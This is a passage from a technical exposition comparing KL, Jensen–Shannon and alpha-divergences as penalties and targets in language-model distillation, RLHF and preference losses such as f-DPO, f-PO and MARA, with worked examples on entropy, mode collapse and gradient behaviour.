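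Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, obtain the same limits and the same factor, but their λ is the teacher's share of the mixture, so their 0.25 is 0.75 here. Following common implementations, they use the exact KLs at the two ends and the unscaled formula in between, so the curvature at u = 1 jumps from 1 to about 0.01 when λ moves from 0 to 0.01. They argue that this does little harm in distillation because Adam, the usual optimizer, is almost insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. That argument holds only if the divergence is the entire loss. In preference optimization, the objective also includes a reward, so the same jump would make the penalty a hundred times weaker relative to that reward.

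Distillation researchers had used the family for some years before that. In *DistillSpec*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2023) included it among the losses for training a small model to draft text that a larger one checks, and found that the best divergence depended on the task and decoding method. The effect of λ may not be smooth. In Zucchet and Linderman's toy model of next-token prediction, entropy changed gradually with λ early in training but abruptly at convergence.

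### Three different midpoints

Jensen–Shannon, the midpoint of its family at λ = 1/2, is symmetric in the two models, as is the squared Hellinger distance, the alpha-divergence at α = 1/2. But Jensen–Shannon is not an alpha-divergence for any α. Every alpha-divergence has a rescaled curvature that is a power of u, and the rescaled curvature of Jensen–Shannon, 2/(u(1 + u)), is not a power of u.

Its effective α shows how the two are related. For any λ,

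effective α = λu / (1 − λ + λu)

This is the probability that an answer drawn from the mixture came from the policy. At u = 1 it equals λ, so the rescaled Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves like an alpha-divergence with α = λ when u is close to 1. Farther away, the effective α changes with u. With λ = 1/2, it is 0.01 for an answer that the policy has made a hundred times rarer and 0.99 for one that it has made a hundred times more common, whereas for Hellinger it is 1/2 at every u. Jensen–Shannon therefore has the shape of reverse KL where the policy lowers an answer's probability and the shape of forward KL where the policy raises it.

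The Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the two KLs, is a third symmetric compromise. Halving it gives it the same curvature at u = 1. Its effective α is 1/(1 + u), which changes with u in the opposite direction, so it behaves like forward KL where the policy lowers a probability and like reverse KL where it raises one.

| Divergence, with curvature 1 at u = 1 | Dropped entirely (u = 0) | 100 times rarer | Twice as common | 100 times more common | New answer, per unit of policy probability |
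|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.94 | 0.386 | 362 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon (λ = 1/2) | 1.39 | 1.29 | 0.340 | 129 | 1.39 |
| Squared Hellinger (α = 1/2) | 2 | 1.62 | 0.343 | 162 | 2 |
| Half the Jeffreys divergence | infinite | 2.28 | 0.347 | 228 | infinite |
| Forward KL | infinite | 3.62 | 0.307 | 94 | 1 |

All columns but the last give the penalty per unit of reference probability. The three midpoints differ by about 2% for an answer that has become twice as common, but they differ more for extreme changes. Each KL penalizes one kind of large change heavily and the other lightly. Jeffreys penalizes both kinds heavily, Jensen–Shannon penalizes both lightly, and Hellinger lies between them.

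At the same local strength, Jensen–Shannon protects rare answers only a little more than reverse KL does, which limits its use as a remedy for lost diversity. Its penalty for abandoning an answer altogether is 1.39, much nearer to reverse KL's 1 than to forward KL's infinity. The larger change from reverse KL is a much smaller penalty for adding new answers.

The two families also differ near the reverse KL end. For an answer that the reference model never produces, the penalty per unit of policy probability is 10 at α = 0.1 but only 2.6 for rescaled Jensen–Shannon at λ = 0.1, because the Jensen–Shannon penalty grows with log(1/λ) rather than 1/λ. As the parameter increases from zero, rescaled Jensen–Shannon therefore departs from reverse KL faster than the α-divergence does. In the example with the narrow and broad policies, the ranking flips at λ ≈ 0.038, compared with α ≈ 0.065.

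The contrast is greater for whole answers, where ratios in the thousands are common. At such ratios, the effective α of Jensen–Shannon is almost always close to 0 or 1, while Hellinger would still apply an intermediate α.

### Equal β does not mean equal strength

Rescaling matters most when an experiment changes the divergence and keeps the penalty coefficient β fixed. In f-DPO, Wang and colleagues use a Jensen–Shannon generator whose slope is

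f′(u) = log( 2u / (1 + u) )

Its derivative is 1/(u(1 + u)), which equals 1/2 at u = 1. For both KLs and every alpha-divergence, the value is 1. At equal β, f-DPO's Jensen–Shannon penalty is therefore half as strong as a KL penalty for small departures from the reference model. The textbook definition averages the two KLs to the mixture, whereas f-DPO adds them, so the textbook penalty would be a quarter as strong as a KL penalty. The chi-squared generator in the same list, (u − 1)², has a curvature of 2, so its penalty is locally four times as strong as f-DPO's Jensen–Shannon penalty.

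The effect is visible in the policy that maximizes the penalized reward, for which Wang and colleagues show that β · f′(u) equals the answer's reward minus a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. When β = 0.1 and the generators are shifted to have zero slope at u = 1, an answer whose reward is 0.01 above the constant becomes 11% more common with reverse KL and 24% more common with f-DPO's Jensen–Shannon. Doubling β to 0.2 reduces the Jensen–Shannon increase to 11%.

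Comparing divergences at equal β therefore changes both the shape of the penalty and its strength. If Jensen–Shannon obtains a higher reward than KL, the weaker penalty may account for some or all of the gain. The same applies to skewed KLs, whose local strength falls as (1 − s)², and to generalized Jensen–Shannon without rescaling, whose local strength varies with λ(1 − λ).

Doubling β removes the mismatch only near u = 1. Zucchet and Linderman warn that a small average KL does not guarantee that every ratio is near 1, because tokens with little probability hardly affect the average, and the divergences disagree most on those tokens. For an answer that has become a hundred times more common, f-DPO's Jensen–Shannon penalty is about a third of reverse KL's, even with β doubled. No single correction to β can make the two penalties equal at every ratio, so a fair comparison has to try several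 values of β for each divergence and compare the best results.

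## Two roles of the divergence: a penalty for leaving the reference, or a distance to a target

A training method can use a divergence as a penalty or as a loss. It can subtract the divergence from the reward, as RLHF does, to penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model. Or it can first fix a target distribution and then train the policy to minimize the divergence between the policy and that target. Some methods do both in turn. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of recorded actions. It treats the two divergences as separate choices, using one to define the best policy and the other to fit a neural network to that policy.

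When the divergence is a penalty for leaving the reference, α affects which policy is best. When it is a distance to a fixed target, the target is the best policy for every α, and α affects only how the loss ranks the other policies.

### The best policy for each α

With the alpha-divergence as the penalty, training maximizes

(average of r(x, y) over answers drawn from π) − β · D_α(π, ref)

At the maximum, β·f′(u) equals the answer's reward minus a shared constant c, the condition from Wang and colleagues that the previous section used. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one answer to another would raise the objective. With f′(u) = (1 − u^(−α))/α, solving for u gives

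u = ( 1 − α(r − c)/β )^(−1/α)

Before f-DPO, *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) covered KL and alpha-divergence penalties in reinforcement learning more broadly.

Answers with a reward above the threshold c become more common than under the reference model, and answers with a reward below it become rarer. Raising c lowers every u, so exactly one value of c makes the probabilities add up to one. As α approaches 0, the formula tends to exp((r − c)/β), which is the exponential tilt π★ with c = β log Z. At α = 1, it becomes β/(β + c − r). For α between 0 and 1, one usually has to find c numerically.

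For α from 0 to 1, u is never zero, so the best policy keeps every answer the reference model can produce. Outside that range, the best policy can drop some of these answers. At α = −1, the chi-squared penalty, the formula is 1 + (r − c)/β. When the reward is low enough to make this negative, the best policy gives the answer zero probability. Zhu and colleagues use this cutoff to filter out low-value actions.

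Comparing two answers removes c:

u₂^(−α) − u₁^(−α) = α(r₁ − r₂)/β

In the limit α = 0, a reward gap changes the log odds by the gap divided by β. For larger α, the same gap changes a power of the ratio instead of its logarithm, and the effect on the policy can be larger or smaller than at α = 0.

### Three answers, two penalty coefficients

Take a reference model that gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The best answer is therefore the rarest. These are the exact optima (entropy in natural units, with a maximum of 1.099 for three answers):

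| β | α | Best policy | Expected reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (reverse KL) | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | 1.064 | 1.091 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.271, 0.308, 0.421 | 1.150 | 1.081 |
| 1 | 1 (forward KL) | 0.272, 0.248, 0.480 | 1.208 | 1.052 |
| 0.2 | 0 (reverse KL) | 0.000, 0.020, 0.980 | 1.980 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.021, 0.038, 0.941 | 1.920 | 0.262 |
| 0.2 | 1 (forward KL) | 0.059, 0.059, 0.882 | 1.823 | 0.445 |

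At β = 1, forward KL gives more reward and less entropy than reverse KL, contrary to its reputation. At β = 0.2, it gives less reward and more entropy. The two policies have equal reward at a β of about 0.52 and equal entropy at about 0.47, so at β = 0.5 the forward KL policy has slightly less of both.

Both results follow from forward KL's lighter penalty for inflating an answer and heavier one for dropping it. With a strong penalty, the main change is that the rare third answer grows, and it grows more under forward KL. With a weak penalty, the third answer has most of the probability in either case, and the policies differ mainly in what they leave to the other two. For an answer whose reward is Δ below the best, the comparison formula gives, for small β,

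u ≈ ( β / (αΔ) )^(1/α)

Halving β therefore halves the answer's remaining probability at α = 1 and quarters it at α = 1/2. Under reverse KL, this probability shrinks like e^(−Δ/β), faster than any power of β.

So at small β, a forward KL penalty keeps more probability on answers other than the best, but it hardly separates mediocre answers from bad ones. In the last row of the table, the worst answer has twice the reward gap of the middle one, but the two are equally likely because the reference model made the worst answer twice as likely.

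### When α and β do the same thing

Suppose rewards take only two values, as when a program marks answers correct or incorrect. Since u depends only on the reward, all correct answers change by one factor and all incorrect answers by another. The relative probabilities among correct answers therefore stay as they were under the reference model, and α and β affect only the total share of correct answers. If the reference model is correct 20% of the time, a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.167 raises that share to 99%, and a forward KL penalty with β = 0.0125 produces the same policy. So with two-valued rewards, any optimal policy reached by changing α in the penalty can also be reached by changing β.

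This matters for an example that Zhu and colleagues use to argue for symmetric penalties. A policy chooses between two actions (a two-armed bandit). The reference policy takes the first action 98% of the time, but the second has the higher value, 0.6 against 0. The best policy takes the second action only 6.3% of the time with a KL(π ‖ ref) penalty, but 90.5% with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the asymmetry of KL, which heavily penalizes actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

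Most of the difference arises because the Jensen–Shannon penalty is weaker than KL's. Their figures correspond to a penalty coefficient of 0.5 with the textbook Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose curvature at u = 1 is a quarter of KL's. Multiplying the Jensen–Shannon penalty by four, to match KL for small changes, lowers 90.5% to 12.3%. That is still about twice reverse KL's figure, so the shape of the penalty has some effect, but this effect doesn't require symmetry, since forward KL, which isn't symmetric, gives 23.7%. Because a single number describes any policy over two actions, reverse KL can also put 90.5% on the good action if its coefficient is reduced to about 0.098.

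A second example in the same paper shows the danger of penalizing a policy too lightly for making rare answers more likely. The reference policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The third has a true value of −6, but its learned estimate is 8 too high, which makes it look like the best action. With a KL(π ‖ ref) penalty, the best policy takes this bad action 7.2% of the time. With KL(ref ‖ π), it does so 51.9% of the time, and the average true value falls from 0.48 to −2.64. (Zhu and colleagues call the first of these forward KL and the second reverse KL.) With the Jeffreys divergence, which penalizes both large increases and large decreases in probability, the policy takes the bad action only 3.6% of the time. At the same coefficient of 0.5, the textbook Jensen–Shannon penalty, which did so well in the two-action example, would put about 98% of the probability on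 the bad action. Quadrupling the coefficient would still leave 46% there.

Whole answers from a language model can be far rarer than one in a hundred. Suppose one answer has a reference probability of one in a billion and a reward of 1, while all the others have a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy under reverse KL gives that answer a probability of about 0.002%. The probability rises to 71% at α = 0.1 and 90% under forward KL, because the penalty for adding new answers is at most 1/α per unit of policy probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proves the limiting case, that with a forward KL penalty the best policy may use answers the reference model never produces if their reward is high enough.

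If that reward is genuine, the policy has found a valuable answer, but if it is an error in the reward model, the penalty has failed to keep the policy from exploiting the error, which is one of its main purposes. In practice, a policy that learns from its own samples would almost never sample a one-in-a-billion answer, so the exact optimum overstates both the possible gain and the risk.

### No α beats reverse KL on reverse KL's own frontier

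A common way to compare methods is to plot expected reward against KL(π ‖ ref). If the optimization is exact, one can prove that reverse KL wins this comparison. Let π★ be the exponential tilt for some β, and let π be any other policy. Taking the logarithm of π★ = ref · exp(r/β)/Z and averaging over answers from π gives

KL(π ‖ π★) = KL(π ‖ ref) − (expected reward of π)/β + log Z

The same equation holds with π★ in place of π, and its left side is then zero. Subtract one from the other, and suppose that the two policies have the same expected reward. The reward terms cancel, leaving

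KL(π ‖ ref) − KL(π★ ‖ ref) = KL(π ‖ π★)

The right side is never negative and is zero only when the policies are identical. The exponential tilt therefore has the least reverse KL of all policies with the same expected reward. As β falls from infinity towards zero, the tilt's expected reward rises from the reference model's towards the maximum, so for any policy that improves on the reference model, some tilt has the same expected reward and no more reverse KL. The proof also covers averages over many prompts, as long as they share the same β.

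Each penalty is best on the frontier that uses its own divergence as the axis. In the three-answer example, the forward KL policy at β = 1 has an expected reward of 1.208 and a reverse KL of 0.491. An exponential tilt with β = 0.81, which gives the answers probabilities of 0.213, 0.366 and 0.421, has the same expected reward but a lower reverse KL of 0.458. The order reverses when the axis is forward KL, which is 0.375 for the forward KL policy and 0.419 for the tilt.

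Entropy is neither of the two divergences, so it gives a fairer comparison, and in this example it counts against forward KL. At an expected reward of 1.208, the reverse KL tilt has an entropy of 1.061 and the forward KL policy has 1.052. At β = 0.2, the forward KL policy looked much more diverse than the reverse KL policy, but it also had less reward. A tilt with β = 0.35 matches the forward KL policy's reward of 1.823, with probabilities of 0.017, 0.144 and 0.839. This tilt has more entropy than the forward KL policy (0.494 against 0.445) and produces the worst answer less than a third as often.

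Forward KL does not always have the lower entropy. At equal reward, it puts less probability on the middle answer and more on the two extremes than reverse KL does, which lowers entropy if the middle answer was not especially common to begin with. With the same rewards but a reference model dominated by the middle answer, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), forward KL has the higher entropy at an expected reward of 1.2 (0.755 against 0.689 for reverse KL).

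If an experiment finds that another α gives more reward for the same reverse KL, at least one assumption of the proof must have failed. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or the network may be unable to represent it. The evaluation reward may also differ from the training reward, and the tilt is the best policy only for the reward it was computed from. Statistical noise or an incomplete search over β can also make another α look better. A gain in entropy or pass@k does not contradict the theorem, which covers only reward and reverse KL.

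### As a distance, α matters only when the policy falls short

Now let the loss be D_α(π, t), where t is a fixed target distribution, with no separate reward term. If the policy can match t exactly, the optimum is π = t for every α and for both KLs, however narrow or broad t is.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* illustrates this with a target that has two peaks. When the policy is a single bell curve with an adjustable centre and width, reverse KL fits one peak and forward KL spreads across both, as the textbooks describe. When the policy has a free probability for each option, either direction reproduces both peaks.

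Zhu and colleagues show how much can depend on the choice when the policy can't reach the target. Their target is (0.05, 0.70, 0.25), and the only available policies are A = (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) and B = (0.20, 0.05, 0.75):

| | Policy A | Policy B | Closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ target), reverse | 1.708 | 0.969 | B |
| KL(target ‖ π), forward | 1.172 | 1.503 | A |

Suppose this target is the optimum of a reward with a reverse KL penalty. By the identity from the frontier proof, a policy's penalized reward is lower than the optimum by β · KL(π ‖ target). Fitting with forward KL selects A, whose penalized reward is 0.739β lower than B's. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the divergence used for fitting should match the one used in the penalty. The argument is sound if the goal is to maximize the penalized reward. If the target is valuable in itself, for instance because it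 covers many correct answers, there is no reason to prefer the divergence that defined it.

The direction that covers more isn't always better for a limited policy. In another of their examples, the allowed actions lie between −1 and 1, the target is concentrated near −1, and the policy is again a bell curve. Fitting with forward KL gives a wide curve with 18.8% of its probability outside the allowed range. A Jensen–Shannon fit has only 3.3% outside and earns a reward of 0.70, compared with 0.38 for forward KL.

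Jensen–Shannon has its own drawback in training, since it gives hardly any signal about which way to move when the two distributions are far apart. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the slope of the divergence with respect to the distance between their means is 0.07 at a distance of 4 but 0.0002 at a distance of 8, where the divergence has almost reached its maximum. The optimum is still the same as for any other divergence.

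### Does the usual intuition survive in penalized reward?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue against carrying the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" over to penalties. Their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, is the conference version of the preprint with the two-peaked target. In their view, a language model is flexible enough that one should first ask what the optimum of the objective looks like. The reward, the reference model, β and the type of penalty jointly determine that optimum. If the optimum is itself concentrated, as they find for both KLs under common settings, a narrow model is evidence that training worked.

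With β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that were equally likely under the reference model leads to odds of e^100, or about 10^43 to 1, under reverse KL. When two answers have equal rewards, their relative probabilities stay at their reference values. If the reference model preferred one correct answer to another by 15 to 1, so does the best policy, and lowering β makes no difference. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this for both KLs, and the formula for u extends it to every α.

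*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related claim that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing expected reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum under a KL penalty does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This result still allows the policy to put nearly all its probability on one answer. In the three-answer example at β = 0.2, every answer keeps some probability under reverse KL, but one of them has 98%.

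In the example, the direction of KL alone does not determine which policy is broader, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues' main claim. They also derive that two answers become equally likely under reverse KL when β equals the reward gap divided by the difference in log reference probabilities, which is 0.91 for the second and third answers. Under forward KL, these two answers become equally likely at β = 1.56, so as the penalty weakens, the rare, high-reward answer becomes the more likely of the two sooner under forward KL, the supposedly mass-covering direction.

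At very small β, however, the type of penalty matters more than their summary suggests. For two equally likely answers with a reward gap of 0.1, at β = 0.001, the worse answer keeps a probability of about 1 in 200 under forward KL and 1 in 5,000 under α = 1/2. These policies have also collapsed by any ordinary standard, but a system that draws several hundred samples would probably see the second answer under forward KL and never under reverse KL.

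GX-Chen and colleagues' second objection is about gradients. Maximizing reward with a reverse KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing a reverse KL to π★, but they prove that no such equivalence holds for forward KL. For the gradient of the reward with a forward KL penalty to match that of a forward KL to a target, the target would have to contain a term r·π, so it would change with the policy.

One can say more exactly what replaces it. Zhu and colleagues show that when the penalty is a Bregman divergence, the shortfall from the best penalized reward is also a Bregman divergence, between the policy and the optimum. The same calculation works for any alpha-divergence penalty. Write π° for the best policy, u° for its ratio to the reference model, and J for the penalized reward. At the optimum r = β·f′(u°) + c, so the shortfall is

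J(π°) − J(π) = β Σ ref · [ f(u) − f(u°) − f′(u°)(u − u°) ]

The bracket is the gap between f and its tangent at u°. For the alpha generator it equals (u°)^(1−α) · f(π/π°), which gives

J(π°) − J(π) = β Σ ref^α · (π°)^(1−α) · f(π/π°)

In an ordinary alpha-divergence from π to π°, the weight in front of f would be π° alone. At α = 0 the weights agree, and the sum is the reverse KL to π★. At α = 1 the weight is ref, so the loss has the shape of forward KL but takes its weights from the reference model. A forward KL penalty therefore still grows without limit as the probability of an answer approaches zero, but it most strongly discourages dropping the answers that the reference model produced often, whatever their reward. In the example at β = 0.2, the worst answer has weight 0.6 in the sum, although the best policy gives it a probability of only 0.059.

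The two roles also differ in the factor β, which multiplies the divergence when it is a penalty. Suppose the optimum gives equal probability to two groups of answers and the policy abandons one of them. With a reverse KL penalty, the objective falls short of its optimum by β log 2, which at β = 0.001 is 0.0007 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Training noise can easily hide a difference that small. With a forward KL penalty, the shortfall has no upper limit, but it is also multiplied by β and grows only with the logarithm of how rare the abandoned answers have become. When the divergence is a distance to a target and makes up the entire loss, there is no reward term to outweigh it.

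Those who match targets can reply on this basis. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that the target of α-DPG, the reference model restricted to correct answers, has the smallest KL(target ‖ ref) of all distributions that are always correct. This target is also the limit of π★ as β approaches zero when the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with a small reverse KL penalty therefore has nearly the same optimum as α-DPG, and that optimum is as diverse among correct answers as the reference model. On this account, the problem is that the policy does not reach that optimum. As β shrinks, the expected reward dominates the gradient, and little keeps the policy near the rest of the target. Changing α in the distance helps because it changes which imperfect policies training favors.

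The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the target is diverse enough and whether training gets close to it. One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments bears on the second point. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. With reverse KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. At the optimum, however, equal rewards should preserve the base model's ratio between the two numbers. Unless that ratio was already extreme, these runs went past the optimum, and the shape of the optimum cannot fully explain the collapse to one number.

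Their remedy changes the target and leaves the divergence alone. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) picks one good answer z as an anchor and replaces the reward of every answer y above a quality threshold with

r(z) + β( log ref(z) − log ref(y) )

The added term compensates for a low reference probability, so under a reverse KL penalty all the good answers become equally likely at the optimum. In the integer task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. This fits either account, since a bonus for the rarer number both improves the target and counteracts drift during training.

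A 1.7-billion-parameter chat model gave 4.01 distinct kinds of answer to open-ended questions before training and 3.88 after ordinary training. With MARA, it gave 4.14 under a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 under a forward one. The forward version also scored higher on a separate reward model, 1.60 against 1.45. These differences between the two versions are about one standard error or slightly more, too small to establish that the direction of the KL penalty still matters once the target is broad. Diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, was 0.186 and 0.193 in the two versions, about the same as after ordinary training and below the base model's 0.220.

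## How the parameter enters losses trained on preference pairs

Preference pairs don't include reward values, so a loss trained on them has to express the reward through the policy. DPO does this for a reverse KL penalty, and f-DPO, from Wang and colleagues, does it for other penalties. f-PO, from Han and colleagues, keeps DPO's reward but changes how the loss compares the policy with the recorded choices. Both f-DPO and f-PO have a parameter α, and DPO corresponds to α = 0 in f-DPO and α = 1 in f-PO.

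### Deriving the f-DPO loss

For each prompt, Wang and colleagues maximize the expected reward minus β · D_f(π, ref) under two constraints: the probabilities must add up to one, and none may be negative. The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint. At the optimum, every answer then satisfies

r(x, y) = β f′(u) + c(x) − k(x, y)

Here c(x) is the constant from the previous section, which is the same for all answers to a prompt. The term k(x, y) comes from the constraint that probabilities can't be negative. It can be positive only for answers to which the best policy gives zero probability, and it is zero for all others.

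Within a pair, c(x) cancels, as Z(x) does in DPO. The term k(x, y) differs between answers and would not cancel, so the method needs a divergence for which the best policy never reduces an answer's probability to zero. This holds if f′(u) falls without limit as u approaches zero, a condition Wang and colleagues state as zero lying outside the domain of f′. Raising an answer's probability from zero then reduces the penalty at an initially infinite rate, which no finite difference in reward can outweigh.

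Wang and colleagues first follow DPO in dividing the probabilities by some Z(x) so that they add up to one. This puts Z(x) inside f′, where it cancels only for reverse KL, because the logarithm turns a factor into an added constant. The calculation with Lagrange multipliers shows that for other divergences the unknown constant is additive from the start.

With k(x, y) gone, β f′(u) is the answer's implicit reward, up to a constant. Putting it into Bradley–Terry gives the f-DPO loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

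−log σ(m), where m = β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l)

The margin m is the gap between the two implicit rewards. For the four penalties that matter most here, it is

reverse KL: m = β( log u_w − log u_l )

Jensen–Shannon: m = β( log( u_w / (1 + u_w) ) − log( u_l / (1 + u_l) ) )

alpha-divergence: m = (β/α)( u_l^(−α) − u_w^(−α) )

forward KL: m = β( 1/u_l − 1/u_w )

The first line is DPO. The third tends to the first as α approaches 0 and equals the fourth at α = 1.

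### Which divergences qualify

In the alpha family, f′(u) falls without limit as u approaches zero when α ≥ 0. When α is negative, f′(u) falls only to 1/α, so chi-squared, which has a negative α, fails the test. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, also fails because its slope takes only two values.

Skewed reverse KL qualifies for any skew weight s below 1, because its slope contains log u. Generalized Jensen–Shannon qualifies for the same reason. Skewed forward KL does not. Its slope is

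f′(u) = −(1 − s) / ( s + (1 − s)u )

which stops at −(1 − s)/s when u reaches zero. With s = 0.1 the slope is −9 at u = 0 and −0.9 at u = 1. The best policy therefore drops any answer whose reward is more than 8.1β below that of an answer with unchanged probability. At β = 0.1 this is a gap of 0.81, which corresponds to losing 69% of comparisons, hardly a reason to eliminate an answer.

One could still train with this loss, since a language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. But the mixing, though convenient in distillation, makes skewed forward KL unsuitable for a DPO-style loss because it would confine all the implicit rewards to a range of 9β. At β = 0.1, the largest possible margin would be 0.9, so the policy could not represent a preference probability above 71%.

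### What α does to the gradient

Training changes the policy's log-probabilities, so what matters is how fast the implicit reward changes with log π(y|x). Since u is proportional to π, the rate is β · u · f″(u). For the alpha-divergence this equals β · u^(−α), and the gradient of the loss is

−β σ(−m) · [ u_w^(−α) ∇log π(y_w|x) − u_l^(−α) ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

The factor σ(−m) is DPO's familiar weight, close to 1 for pairs in the wrong order and close to 0 for pairs with a large margin. The powers of u are new. They equal 1 at the start of training, so the first update is the same for every α. After that they depend on how far each answer has moved from the reference model:

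| Log ratio, log u | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon, 1/(1 + u) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

A log ratio of −10 is ordinary for a whole answer. A policy reaches it on a 400-token answer by making each token 2.5% less likely on average. Longer answers reach it with a smaller average change per token, so α also changes the relative influence of long and short answers.

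Jensen–Shannon is again close to reverse KL for rare answers and to forward KL for common ones. Skewed reverse KL behaves similarly, with a factor that approaches 1 for very rare answers and 0 for very common ones. In skewed forward KL, even a little mixing (s = 0.1) reduces the factor at a log ratio of −10 from 22,026 to 0.004, so a preferred answer that had fallen this far would get almost no upward push.

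These factors affect stability most when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order. Suppose β = 0.1, the preferred answer has a log ratio of −10 and the rejected answer has a log ratio of 0. The coefficient on the preferred answer's gradient is 0.07 in DPO, about 15 at α = 0.5 and about 2,200 with forward KL. If training caps the size of each update, as is common, one such pair can determine most of the update for its batch. The term 1/u also exceeds the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold once the log ratio drops below about −88.7. A 400-token answer reaches that limit when its tokens are on average 20% less likely than under the reference model. At α = 0.5, the limit is a log ratio of about −177.

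Wang and colleagues report a different instability in PPO. They first subtracted each sample's divergence penalty from its reward. With forward KL, this penalty is βt log t, where t = 1/u, so a log ratio of −10 gives a penalty of about 220,000β. PPO also trains a second network to predict future rewards, and this network could not learn accurate predictions from such erratic values. Moving the penalty out of the reward and into a separate loss term helped. The f-DPO loss needs no such network, so it avoids this problem, but it still contains the large powers of u.

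### Preferred answers that become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. The implicit reward of the preferred answers fell below zero while the gap to the rejected answers kept growing, and the same pattern appeared in summarization. A negative implicit reward means that the policy produces the preferred answer less often than the reference model does, so the lost probability has gone to other answers, possibly ones that nobody rated.

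They blame this for DPO's poor results in mathematics, where the preferred answer is often the only correct one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, DPO lowered the model's score from 28.1 to 21.8. Their method, Cal-DPO, adds two squared errors to the loss, which pull log u_w towards 1/(2β) and log u_l towards −1/(2β). With these terms, the preferred answers' rewards stayed positive and the score rose to 34.9. However, SLiC, another pairwise loss, scored 33.7 without such terms, so fixing the level of the rewards is not the only way to avoid the damage.

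For α above zero, the implicit reward in the f-DPO loss can exceed its value at u = 1 by at most β/α, so a policy gains little by making the preferred answer more likely. Most of the margin has to come from making the rejected answer less likely. A larger α therefore does not protect the preferred answers in the way its higher penalty for dropping answers might suggest.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the loss has to fit a 90% preference, which requires a margin of 2.2. The table shows how many times less likely the rejected answer must be than under the reference model.

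| Preferred answer | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | α = 0.5 | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times rarer | 35 billion | 38 billion | 200 | 32 |
| Unchanged | 3.5 billion | 7.0 billion | 144 | 23 |
| 10 times more common | 350 million | 3.8 billion | 128 | 22 |

With forward KL, making the preferred answer ten times more likely reduces the required fall in the rejected answer's probability only from 23-fold to 22-fold. The main effect of the larger α is that the rejected answer needs to become only 23 times less likely, instead of billions of times. At equal β, a policy trained with a larger α can therefore satisfy the same preferences while staying much closer to the reference model.

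The loss can even favour making both answers less likely. With forward KL, a policy that leaves the preferred answer's probability unchanged and halves the rejected answer's has a margin of β(2 − 1) = β. A second policy that divides the preferred answer's probability by 11 and the rejected answer's by 12 has a margin of β(12 − 11) = β. The two have the same loss, although the second makes both answers much less likely and barely changes their relative probability. DPO gives them different margins, 0.69β and 0.09β.

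More generally, if a pair is in the right order and the ratio between u_w and u_l stays fixed, lowering the probability of both answers increases the margin for every α above zero, whereas in DPO it leaves the margin unchanged. The gradient also tends to lower both, because it pushes the rejected answer down (u_w/u_l)^α times as strongly as it pushes the preferred one up. Once both have fallen, the loss does little to raise them again. With β = 0.1 and log ratios of −10 for the preferred answer and −12 for the rejected one, DPO still gives the pair a weight of 0.45. At α = 0.5, the margin is 51 and the weight is practically zero.

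Pairs in the wrong order have the opposite effect, because their upward push on the preferred answer is stronger than their downward push on the rejected one. Normalization would also prevent a general decline in probability if the pairs covered every possible answer. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so the rest can gain the probability that the rated answers lose. A higher α in f-DPO therefore does not fix the decline in the probability of preferred answers, and it may make the decline worse.

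### f-PO: matching the answers in a comparison

Han and colleagues use the divergence as a distance to a target instead of a penalty. They draw K answers to a prompt from the reference model and build two distributions over them. The distribution from the policy gives answer i a probability proportional to u_i^β, and the one from the reward gives it a probability proportional to exp(r_i). The loss is an f-divergence from the first to the second. Both distributions are normalized over the K answers instead of all possible answers, so there is no unknown constant to cancel and no condition on f′ at zero.

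With a single pair, the policy's share for the preferred answer is

q = σ( β log u_w − β log u_l )

which is the probability that DPO predicts for the recorded choice. When the data contain no reward values, Han and colleagues give the preferred answer a target share of 1 − ε and the rejected one a share of ε, with ε = 0.001. The small ε keeps the loss finite. The loss for the pair is then

(1 − ε) f( q/(1 − ε) ) + ε f( (1 − q)/ε )

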